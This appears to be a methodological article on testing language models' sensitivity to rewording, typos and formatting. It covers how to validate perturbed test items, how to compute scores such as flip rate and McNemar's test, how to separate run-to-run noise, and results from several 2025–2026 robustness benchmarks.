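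Golsefid also used a language model to judge whether added sentences were irrelevant, which should catch the example with the eggs. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed every check, but this isn't an estimate of how many were valid, partly because the program also rejected some for adding too little text. Golsefid acknowledges that the automatic judges may be wrong and recommends comparing a sample with human ratings.

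Entailment tests also work poorly on questions, because a question is neither true nor false. Entailment models are also trained on datasets like MNLI, in which some of the labels are disputed.

### Language models as judges of meaning

An LLM judge can assess questions, and the tester can specify what must stay the same. The judge may miss the paraphraser's errors because it has the same weaknesses, and this risk is greatest when one model does both jobs. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, judged whether they asked for the same information, and was one of the 13 models tested.

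The researchers checked the rewordings with a two-way entailment test from a different model, requiring a score of at least 0.75. Annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. A stricter check with several judges left the conclusions unchanged. Using the tested model as the filter is a further concern, even when its decisions agree with people's. It discards rewordings that it classifies as different in meaning from the original, and those are the ones most likely to change its answer.

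A judge's standard may also be looser than its instructions suggest. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) validated a small judge, which was told to "be strict", on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, using a threshold of 4. A rating of 4 means very similar with minor differences, and a change from a pending payment to a declined one might pass as minor.

Tran (2026) presents *perturber*, software from IBM Research that offers 68 perturbations in 11 families. The language model Llama-3.3-70B judged 313 pairs of original and changed text. It accepted every pair in three families: layout changes such as doubled spaces, equivalent forms such as curly and straight quotation marks, and added characters at the start and end. It accepted 74% of pairs with word-level changes, which include typos, synonyms and dropped words.

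All 313 pairs come from six original texts, so a rate of 100% mainly shows that the method works on those six. Tran describes the figures as a demonstration. The 74% is hard to interpret without human ratings, because the judge may have found bad edits or been too strict about harmless ones.

One accepted example looks doubtful. A language model rewrote "What is the capital of France" as a sentence beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as the same. Tran's table cuts off the rest of the sentence, which might justify the verdict. But asking why something happened is normally a different task from asking for a name.

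The judge also gave low ratings to a family of changes that includes some a person might never notice, such as swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones and inserting invisible spaces. A reader sees the same sentence, but a language model receives different character codes. A tester who used this judge as a filter would therefore remove valid items because of the property that makes them difficult for the tested model.

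Tran included two useful safeguards. As a control, the judge also saw edits meant to change the task, such as hidden instructions. It accepted only 15% of these on average, compared with 67% of the edits meant to be harmless. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, because a judge could accept nearly identical texts without being able to compare meanings. An embedding score would have been a poor independent check, since it correlated with the judge's verdicts (0.57). The control would be more demanding if it included small edits that change the meaning, such as "now" to "not".

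### Requiring models to recover the old answer

Another check asks outside models to do the task instead of comparing meanings. If they still give the old answer to the changed item, that answer is presumably still correct. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this check for decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of written text. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each changed item without seeing the recorded answer, and the check required both to give that answer.

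Most of the changes were deliberate attacks, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the check lowered them substantially. Jev, the model the attackers had optimised their edits against, failed on at least one changed version of 69.7% of the samples it had originally got right. Counting only versions that passed the check lowered this to 36.6%. Rates for five other models fell from 39–52% to 12–23%. Bosun had the lowest rate of the five before the check and the highest after it, so the choice of check can change which model looks most robust.

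Lan and colleagues also tested Jev on ordinary paraphrases, four for each sample, written without any feedback from Jev. Across the paper's 16 groups of tasks, Jev failed on at least one paraphrase for about 35 of 1,119 samples. For about 13 of those, it failed on a paraphrase that had passed the check. The failed paraphrases for the other 22 may have been bad, but ten of those samples came from tasks such as spotting spam, identifying unsafe content and rating how relevant a product is to a search. People often disagree about such labels even before the text is edited, so the outside models may have rejected the recorded answer for reasons unrelated to the paraphrase. Running the check on the unedited items as well would show how often this happens.

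A weakness of this check is that it removes valid items that are hard for models along with items the edit spoiled, since two models may fail to recover the answer in either case. Suppose 900 reworded bank messages are all valid, 800 of them clear and 100 difficult. The bank's classifier gets 5% of the clear ones and half of the difficult ones wrong, which is 90 errors, or 10%. If the outside models recover the answer for 95% of the clear messages but only 30% of the difficult ones, 790 messages remain. Even if the classifier's errors are unrelated to theirs within each group, it now makes about 53 errors, or 6.7%. If the classifier and the outside models tend to fail on the same messages, the error rate falls further.

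The check can also admit invalid items, because a model that ignores an edit will give the old answer, and so will one that has memorized a public benchmark question and can answer it without the information that the edit removed. Lan and colleagues added a review for such cases. GPT-5 compared the original and edited requests and rejected changes of fact, quantity or intent, even when the outside models had recovered the answer. People made the final decision on every text edit in the finished benchmark. Testers who lack the resources for such a review could at least have people answer a sample of the items that the models rejected.

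### Looking among the failures

A random sample can suggest that a test is in good order when many of the model's apparent errors come from invalid items. Let v be the share of invalid items, e the model's error rate on valid items, and w the chance that the model loses the mark on an invalid one. Then

share of failures that are invalid = v w / (v w + (1 − v) e).

Suppose 3% of the items are invalid, and the model answers them according to their new meaning as accurately as it answers the valid ones (w = 1 − e).

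| Model's error rate on valid items | Invalid among all items | Invalid among failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 11% |
| 6% | 3% | 33% |
| 1% | 3% | 75% |

As a model improves, invalid items make up a larger share of its failures. A tester who reads 100 random items will find about three invalid ones and may decide to ignore them. But among 100 failures of the model in the last row, about 75 would be invalid items. Wu and colleagues checked the failures of older models on SQuAD and found 86% of them valid. A stronger model would make fewer real errors on the same passages, so the valid share of its failures could be much lower.

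A tester who checks only the failures and deletes the invalid ones can only raise the score, which is unfair because some items that the model got "right" are invalid too. For example, if changing "shop" to "ATM" changed the correct queue and the classifier kept the old one, it was marked right for a wrong answer. The sample should include items that went from right to wrong, items that went from wrong to right, and items with the same result both times. The tester should shuffle them and hide the model's answers, because raters who know they are reading failures may look for excuses or read less carefully.

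Language models can help to find items that may be invalid. Before the human annotation for *TWIST*, three models labelled all 200 items, and for eight of them, at least two models' labels differed from the recorded answer. The researchers reviewed those eight first. When the models' labels only set the order of review, a hard but valid item stays in the test.

### Checklist

- Sample every type and severity of change, and use many different originals.
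- Have at least two people answer each changed item before they see the original or the recorded answer.
- Ask separately about the answer, the meaning and the naturalness of the text.
- Mix in unedited items and items with known faults.
- Report raw agreement and kappa from before any disputed items were dropped.
- Try automatic checks on small changes of meaning, and have people read some of what they reject.
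- Check a sample of each model's failures and successes, with the model's answers hidden.
- Publish the share of valid items for each type of change next to the scores.

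## Scoring the test and separating model errors from invalid items and chance

Suppose the bank tries out a language model in place of its classifier. It sorts 1,000 messages and a reworded version of each, and the tester compares the model's answers with the recorded queues.

| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 820 | 80 | 900 |
| Original: wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
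| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 80 messages that the model got right only in their original form are losses, and the 30 that it got right only after the rewording are gains. Both are called flips, and they can result from a weakness in the model, a bad rewording, random variation in the model's output or a scoring program that marks a correct answer as wrong.

### Five scores for the same results

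| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | (80 − 30) / 1,000 | 5 points |
| Relative drop | (80 − 30) / 900 | 5.6% |
| Flip rate | (80 + 30) / 1,000 | 11% |
| Consistency | Share of messages with the same answer in both versions | 87% |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of messages right in every version | 82% |

The average drop in accuracy estimates how many more messages will go to the wrong queue if customers write like the rewordings. It can hide most of what changed, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, although around fifty of each model's answers changed.

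The relative drop is the net loss as a share of the answers that were right before. It helps compare models that start from different accuracies, but the choice of denominator affects how bad the result sounds. Here the model lost 5.6% of its correct answers, while its errors rose by 50%, from 100 to 150. Reporting accuracy both before and after the change avoids this problem.

The flip rate estimates how many results depend on the wording. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, used it to compare language models with compressed versions that need less computing. Accuracy differed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that flips are also common when the model is unchanged. The flip rate also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting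 these would have raised the rates on Dutta's multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

Consistency includes those changes. The 87% in the table assumes that 20 of the 70 messages that were wrong twice went to two different wrong queues. Like other measures that don't use gold labels, consistency gives a perfect score to a model that sends every message to the same queue. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) pairs consistency with a measure of agreement between repeated runs on identical text, which is sensible because a model whose answers often vary on identical text will also vary on paraphrases.

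Worst-case accuracy is a strict measure of reliability, and it depends heavily on the number of versions of each message tested. Suppose the tester adds four more rewordings, and each also turns 80 right answers wrong. If the same 80 messages fail every time, worst-case accuracy stays at 82%. If the failures are independent, it falls to about 57%, and if no message fails on more than one rewording, it falls to 50%.

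A tester can also report the best result over several wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed this alongside the average and a combined score, according to *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026). The best result is useful to a developer who can choose the wording of the instructions, but less useful to a bank that can't control how its customers write.

### Subtracting invalid items and chance flips

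Suppose 2% of the rewordings, or 20 messages, are invalid. If they are spread evenly, 18 of them are among the 900 that the model originally got right. If the model changes its answer on all of these, they account for 18 of the 80 losses.

Suppose the tester also runs the unchanged messages a second time, and 24 answers go from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. Rewording can't have caused those flips, so the tester subtracts 24 from both the losses and the gains.

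| | Losses | Gains | Drop (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 80 | 30 | 5.0 | 11.0% |
| Without invalid items | 62 | 30 | 3.2 | 9.2% |
| Without invalid items or chance flips | 38 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4% |

Invalid items explain more than a third of the drop. Chance explains none of it, because the chance flips cancel, but it explains nearly half of the flips. (The table still divides by 1,000. As a share of the 980 valid messages, the drop is 3.3 points.)

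These corrections rest on several assumptions:

- **The invalid items are spread evenly.** If the bad rewordings were mostly of messages that the model already got wrong, they would explain fewer than 18 losses.
- **The model never gives the old answer to an invalid item.** If it ignored the change of meaning in half of the 18 cases, only 9 losses would be due to invalid items.
- **Chance flips are as common with reworded text as with the originals.** They could be more common if the rewording makes the model less certain.
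- **No message flips for two reasons.** This is the least realistic assumption, because the messages that flip by chance are those the model is unsure about, and a rewording can easily tip those too.
- **The original labels are right and the scoring program recognises every correct answer.**

The invalid share matters most for the drop. The next table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that share.

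| Invalid items | Losses left | Gains left | Drop (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 6 | 5.0 | 6.2% |
| 1% | 47 | 6 | 4.1 | 5.3% |
| 2% | 38 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4% |
| 4% | 20 | 6 | 1.4 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 11 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.7% |

Each additional percentage point of invalid items reduces the drop in accuracy by 0.9 points, so the drop disappears if about 5.6% of items are invalid. If the estimate of 2% came from finding two invalid items in a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Because that range includes 5.6%, a sample of 100 is too small to establish that the model lost any accuracy.

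### Why the same text can get different answers

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely word, its answers to the same prompt sometimes vary. Kübler and colleagues explain that computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer is handling. The small differences can add up until a different word becomes the most likely.

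Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation between runs "prediction noise" and separates it from "data noise", which comes from the choice of test items. If the model gets item i right with probability pᵢ on any one run, then exactly one of two runs is right with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a message that the model sorts correctly 60% of the time, this probability is 48%, even when its text is unchanged.

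To measure prediction noise, the tester runs every item K times and records the share of right answers, p̂ᵢ. The estimated variance is

prediction variance = K / (K − 1) × average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ).

The factor K / (K − 1) corrects the variance estimate, which would otherwise be too low when there are only a few runs. In the example, two runs disagreed on 48 of 1,000 messages, which gives a variance of 0.024. The standard error of one run's accuracy is then √(0.024 / 1,000), or about 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two runs is about 0.7 points, so a 5-point drop is far too large to be prediction noise.

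Some testers instead calculate only the overall accuracy of each run and measure how much it varies between runs, which wastes information. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the item-by-item estimate.

With repeated runs, the tester can also improve on subtracting flips by running both versions of each message perhaps ten times and comparing the shares of right answers. If the model gets a message right in six of ten runs with each version, the rewording shows no effect, so the tester no longer has to assume that no message flips for two reasons. Averaging also makes small differences easier to detect. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a paired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of 8 points, while a comparison of averages can detect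 one of 2 to 4 points. More runs do not reduce the data noise, because the items stay the same.

Run-to-run variation differs widely between tasks. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs disagreed on 221 of 4,116 results, or 5.4%, close to the 4.8% in the example. The paper warns that two runs are too few to tell ordinary variation from a temporary problem with the service during one of them. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), models carried out tasks on websites at temperature 0. A second run changed 12.1% to 14.3% of the results, but the overall success rate moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. Some of that variation may have occurred because the websites kept changes made by earlier runs.

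Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, had three models turn 150 requests into instructions for software tools. Over ten runs at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the requests ever changed between right and wrong. The researchers also tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools. The share of results that differ between two runs or two versions of the prompt can be worked out from the spreads in the paper:

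| Model | Two runs | Two versions (median pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the prompt made no more difference than rerunning the same prompt. The paper concludes that changes to the prompt cause 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns, but this compares the spread of individual results with the spread of averages over 150 requests. Such averages vary about 12 times less than individual results even when the prompt stays the same.

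### Comparing an edit with an ordinary paraphrase

Reruns show how many flips would have happened without any edit, but not whether one kind of edit is worse than others. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone isn't evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

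They also repeated part of the MedPerturb study of gender and tone, using two Llama models and 100 cases. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, the change was larger than the models' random variation. In 12 of those 14, it was not clearly larger than the change caused by paraphrases that altered a similar share of the words. The original study's conclusion about gender and style may therefore largely reflect the models' general sensitivity to wording.

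A tester should compare with reruns to learn whether wording matters at all, and with paraphrases to learn whether gender matters. But some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would hide a real effect of gender, and 100 cases are too few to rule out a small effect.

### McNemar's test

Even if the rewording made no difference to the model's accuracy in general, losses and gains would rarely be exactly equal on 1,000 messages. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for such paired results. If accuracy is really unchanged, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

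(b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 30)² / (80 + 30) ≈ 22.7.

When accuracy is unchanged, this number exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and it reaches 22.7 about twice in a million. The calculation leaves out the 820 messages that were right twice and the 70 that were wrong twice. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version, which gives the probability of at least 80 heads in 110 tosses of a fair coin. This version also works for small numbers of flips, and it tests only for a decline.

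Pairing makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin of error on the 5-point drop is about 2.0 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 2.9.

The test doesn't separate invalid items from model errors, so a drop that comes entirely from wrong labels can still be "significant". The tester should first remove any items known to be invalid. In the example this leaves 62 losses and 30 gains, and the statistic falls to 11.1, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should not subtract the chance flips as well, because the test already allows for them. Subtracting them would leave 38 losses and 6 gains, which would raise the statistic to 23.3 and make the result look more certain than it is.

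With enough items, even a small drop can produce a high statistic. Kübler and colleagues, for example, could attribute a decline of only 0.3% to real damage from compressing a model. A model can also change many of its answers and still get a low statistic, since 50 losses and 50 gains give zero. The test assumes that the items are independent, so a tester with five rewordings of each of 1,000 messages can't count them as 5,000 separate messages.

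### Correct answers that the scoring program missed

Models sometimes lose points because they give the right answer in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from this. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. The questions stayed the same, but the instructions varied in wording, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they told the model to reply.

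They scored the replies in two ways. The first was each benchmark's usual method. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options. For questions about stories, a program counted the words that the reply shared with the recorded answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the recorded answer was "50 years". The second method used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether the model's reply matched the recorded answer, given the question.

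Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions of the instructions under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also became more stable. In this table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order under every version. The last column comes from human marking of one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

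| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result in all 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. The paper also gives higher correlations for the judge, from 0.90 to 0.95, but those include three commercial models. A careful scoring program can be good enough. On MATH, the usual program already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and the judge made almost no difference.

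The human markers agreed closely with the judge, with a kappa of 0.92. This is good evidence that poor scoring caused most of the large swings in average accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the models' answers were stable. Over all six benchmarks, only 73% of questions had the same result in all 12 versions, and on GPQA Diamond nearly half changed at least once. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as a sign of stability, but gains and losses can cancel in the averages here as they do in the bank example. (On MATH, the worked examples in the prompt changed too, so wording may not be the only cause.)

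A bank can check for scoring errors by having someone read the replies behind all 110 flips. If 10 of the 38 remaining losses were correct answers in an unexpected form, the drop would shrink from 3.2 points to 2.2. The reader should check the gains too, since the program may have missed correct answers the first time. In some systems, though, the form of the answer matters. If the software that routes messages accepts only the exact name of a queue, a reply that describes the right queue in other words is still an error, because the customer is left waiting.

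### Sensitivity that remains under better scoring

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed the questions rather than the instructions. They used a language model to replace words with synonyms or rearrange sentences in three benchmarks, and had 23 models answer both versions at temperature 0.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score on SQuAD by 4.2 points when only an exact match counted, 3.4 points with partial credit for shared words, and 1.8 points with a measure of similarity in meaning. More than half of the drop disappeared under this most lenient scoring, but all 23 models still scored lower. The true effect may be larger than 1.8 points, because a similarity measure also gives some credit to wrong answers. On open-ended clinical questions, which a language model graded against detailed criteria, synonyms lowered the average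 score by 1.25 points out of 50. The drop was significant for nine of the 23 models, compared with about one expected by chance.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Xie and colleagues that word choice alone measurably affects the quality of models' output. In its own experiment, models write programs from two descriptions of the same theory. The researchers run these programs on fixed numerical inputs rather than using answer matching or an LLM judge to decide what is correct.

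But better scoring doesn't repair invalid items, which may account for much of the largest drop that Kostić and colleagues found. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. In the paper's example, the program changed the answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed "Expectancy-value", another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the subject well might hesitate over these options, and the paper reports no human check of the rewritten questions.

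The larger models generally lost more accuracy on MMLU, as they would if the rewriting had spoiled some questions. If a tenth of the questions became pure guesswork among four options, a model that had scored 80% would lose about 5.5 points, while one that was already guessing would lose nothing. A real dependence on familiar terms could produce the same pattern, since a model that is only guessing has no accuracy above chance to lose. People who know the subjects would have to answer the rewritten questions to tell these explanations apart.

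## Which kinds of change move models' answers, and by how much

The loss in accuracy depends on the model, the kind of change and how heavily the tester applies it. The broadest recent comparison is *Brittlebench*, from researchers at Meta. Its version of 23 October 2026 applies 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering exam questions, science, logic and maths. It tests the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the November 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the worst change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

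| Group | Edits | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, dropped function words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | Three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

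Reporting the worst edit makes the effects look larger, especially in the word-level group, which has six edits to choose from. The average loss over all six is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The abstract's figure of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when five quotation marks were added to each end of the prompt.

The results don't establish that typos hurt GPT-5 more than Claude. With only six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

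GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding, even the one that only put spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points. Because the loss depends so little on the edit, it may come from something else these runs share, such as replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. The researchers ran each item only once, so running the unedited questions again would help show whether the edits caused the loss.

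### What counts as the same question

*Brittlebench* calls a change "semantics-preserving" if the gold answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. This definition describes label-preserving changes, and it suits a test of accuracy. But it also covers personas and emotional appeals, which change what the prompt says, so a drop in accuracy under these edits isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to wording alone.

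GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest edits (typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words) and found that only five had lost crucial information, for example where an edit broke up "greater than". Three people labelled a smaller sample, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's on 94% of items. The paper doesn't report how many items the people rejected, but if GPT-5 accepted nearly all of that sample too, they must have rejected about 6% of it, compared with GPT-5's 0.2% of the 2,400 questions. If 6% of the questions with typos were invalid, they could explain much of Claude's 4.3-point loss from typos.

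The default settings also produce text very unlike ordinary writing, giving each word a 50% chance of a typo. Claude's largest loss came from inserted spaces, where the program adds one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters. "The shop declined my card this morning." would get about four such gaps. The figures therefore measure how models cope with badly damaged text, and a bank can't use them to predict how many of its customers' messages a model will get wrong.

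### Item difficulty and sensitivity to wording

Some questions are hard for a model in every version, and others are right in one version and wrong in the next. *Brittlebench* separates the two by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of versions of item i that the model gets right. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where V_item is the variance of pᵢ across items and V_prompt is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An item that is always right or always wrong adds nothing to V_prompt. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y), the share of the variance that comes from changes of version.

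This share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. This doesn't mean that wording causes half of the open models' errors. Suppose two models sort 1,000 bank messages, and each message is written in many versions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every version | 800 | 900 |
| Wrong in every version | 100 | 0 |
| Right in half of the versions | 100 | 100 |
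| V_item | 0.1025 | 0.0225 |
| V_prompt | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Brittleness score | 20% | 53% |

Wording affects 100 messages for both models, but model B, the better one, has a brittleness score more than twice as high because it makes no consistent errors. A model that guesses afresh each time would score nearly 100%. The researchers found the highest scores on MMLU and GPQA, and suggest that many models have already mastered the content, which would raise their scores for the same reason as model B's. On GPQA, guessing by the weaker models could also raise the scores.

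With one run per item, V_prompt also includes answers that would have changed without any edit, so the researchers treat it as an upper bound on the effect of the edits. V_prompt is easier to interpret than the share, as long as the models are tested on the same edits.

### Changes in rank

A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt affected the order most. But a ranking counts as changed even if only two models with nearly equal scores swap places, which can happen by chance.

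Kostić and colleagues measured how much the ranking of their 23 models changed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order and falls by 0.02 for each 1% of pairs that swap. When words were replaced with synonyms, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, so only about 3 of the 253 pairs swapped. On clinical questions it was 0.89, or about 14 pairs. If any swap counts as a change, both rankings changed. Someone choosing between two particular models needs to know whether those two swapped and by what margin.

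### Typos and missing accents

Lighter typos do less damage. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed French questions from seven kinds of task by leaving out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removing accents ("ecole" for "école") or replacing letters with neighbouring ones on a French keyboard. At the heavier setting, the apostrophe edits changed about 5% of words and the other two changed about 10%. None of the edits changed numbers. Two language models screened all 4,200 questions with their variants, then three people with good French reviewed a sample, and the researchers replaced four items.

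Six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, both from 2025, lost 0.6 to 1.8 points at the heavier setting. Keyboard typos alone lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Answers that went from right to wrong were mostly those where two options had been nearly tied before the edit. An ordinary spelling checker recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typos in the same share of words but found much larger losses on four English benchmarks. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, lost 9.3 points when typos replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours and 5.0 points when they swapped two letters. On GSM8K maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with keyboard-neighbour typos and to 42.0% with swapped letters.

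The typos may have changed the correct answers to some of those maths problems. The description of the typos doesn't exclude digits, and hitting the next key can turn 16 into 17, while swapping the digits turns it into 61. The researchers report that numbers dominate the failures on GSM8K. In a smaller experiment with the same model, benchmark and typo rate, they describe the typos as preserving the meaning, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 64.2% in one case and 68.2% in the other. MulTypo, which doesn't alter numbers, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.3 points at this rate.

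Neighbouring-key typos also cut Gemma 2 9B's score from 84.3% to 67.3% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, so damaged numbers can't explain everything. Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses to the way models read text in pieces called tokens. A familiar word may be a single token, but a typo breaks it into several rare ones, which draw the model's processing away from the rest of the question. Adding "um" and "you know", which made the prompts longer but left the words intact, hardly changed the scores.

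### Formatting

In early research on formatting, Sclar and colleagues varied only spacing, separators and capital letters, and accuracy on some models of that time changed by up to 76 points, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Eliav tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by giving them the same content as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists).

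Format made little difference when the models had to follow between 10 and 160 rules at once. No model reliably did better with Markdown, and none followed every rule once there were 80. Format mattered much more when the models had to find facts in a very long document about a fictional world. Up to roughly 64,000 tokens, they answered almost perfectly in every format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst format. Near their limits, the models mostly refused to answer and never made up facts. A bank that sends a model one short message at a time is far below those limits.

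Changing the template around a question can still change a recent model's answers on short texts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a legal task where about half of the correct answers are "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with a standard prompt that included worked examples, and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt also left out the examples, so more than the layout changed. Worked examples do not always hurt, though. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that adding a single example substantially lowered models' sensitivity to the prompt.

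### Paraphrases and indirect requests

Two large tests of paraphrase give very different results. In *Brittlebench*, replacing words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than 0.1 points and GPT-5's by 4.8. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU by 9.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 8.8, although these models also date from 2025. One likely reason is that the synonyms in that study also replaced established terms such as "Hierarchy of needs". The smaller drops in *Brittlebench* are better evidence about the effect of good paraphrases, because three people rated its paraphrases and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

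Rearranging sentences without changing their words did less harm than swapping in synonyms, both on MMLU and on other tests. It lowered the 23 models' average score by 2.7 points on SQuAD (scored with partial credit) and by 0.5 out of 50 on the clinical questions.

Paraphrase can matter more when a model has to act. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email assistants built on newer models, mainly GPT-5.6 Terra. A language model rewrote users' requests in different styles, and a second model checked that each rewrite still asked for the same thing. The first row below gives the success rate for the original requests, and the other rows give the change from that rate in percentage points.

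| Request | Questions about old emails | Conversations with tools | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| Wordy | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |

The assistants left out required steps when a request was indirect or formal, but rarely did anything extra. In the office tasks, formal wording raised the share of requests on which the assistant took no action from 0.4% to 12.2%.

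Some of the indirect requests may deserve a different response. If a user writes "I never got round to deleting that invitation", a careful assistant might ask whether to delete it now. The test would count that as a failure because the mailbox wouldn't match the expected state. Two of the researchers checked 120 rewrites and agreed on whether each one made the same request as the original, but that doesn't show whether the assistant should act without asking. This objection is weaker for formal requests, which usually state directly what the user wants.

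The conversation results are also rough because there were only 50 conversations. The concise rewrites were meant as a harmless control, but they still lowered scores by 9.0 points.

### Added text

Wordy requests had a large effect in one version of the email test because they disrupted the search for relevant emails. Before answering a question, the assistant searches the user's archive and reads the five emails that match best. With BM25, an older search method that matches words, wordy requests lowered the score by 26 points because the padding pushed the right email out of the top five. With a newer search method, the score fell by only 3 points. A tester who looked only at the final answers might have tried to fix the language model instead of the search method.

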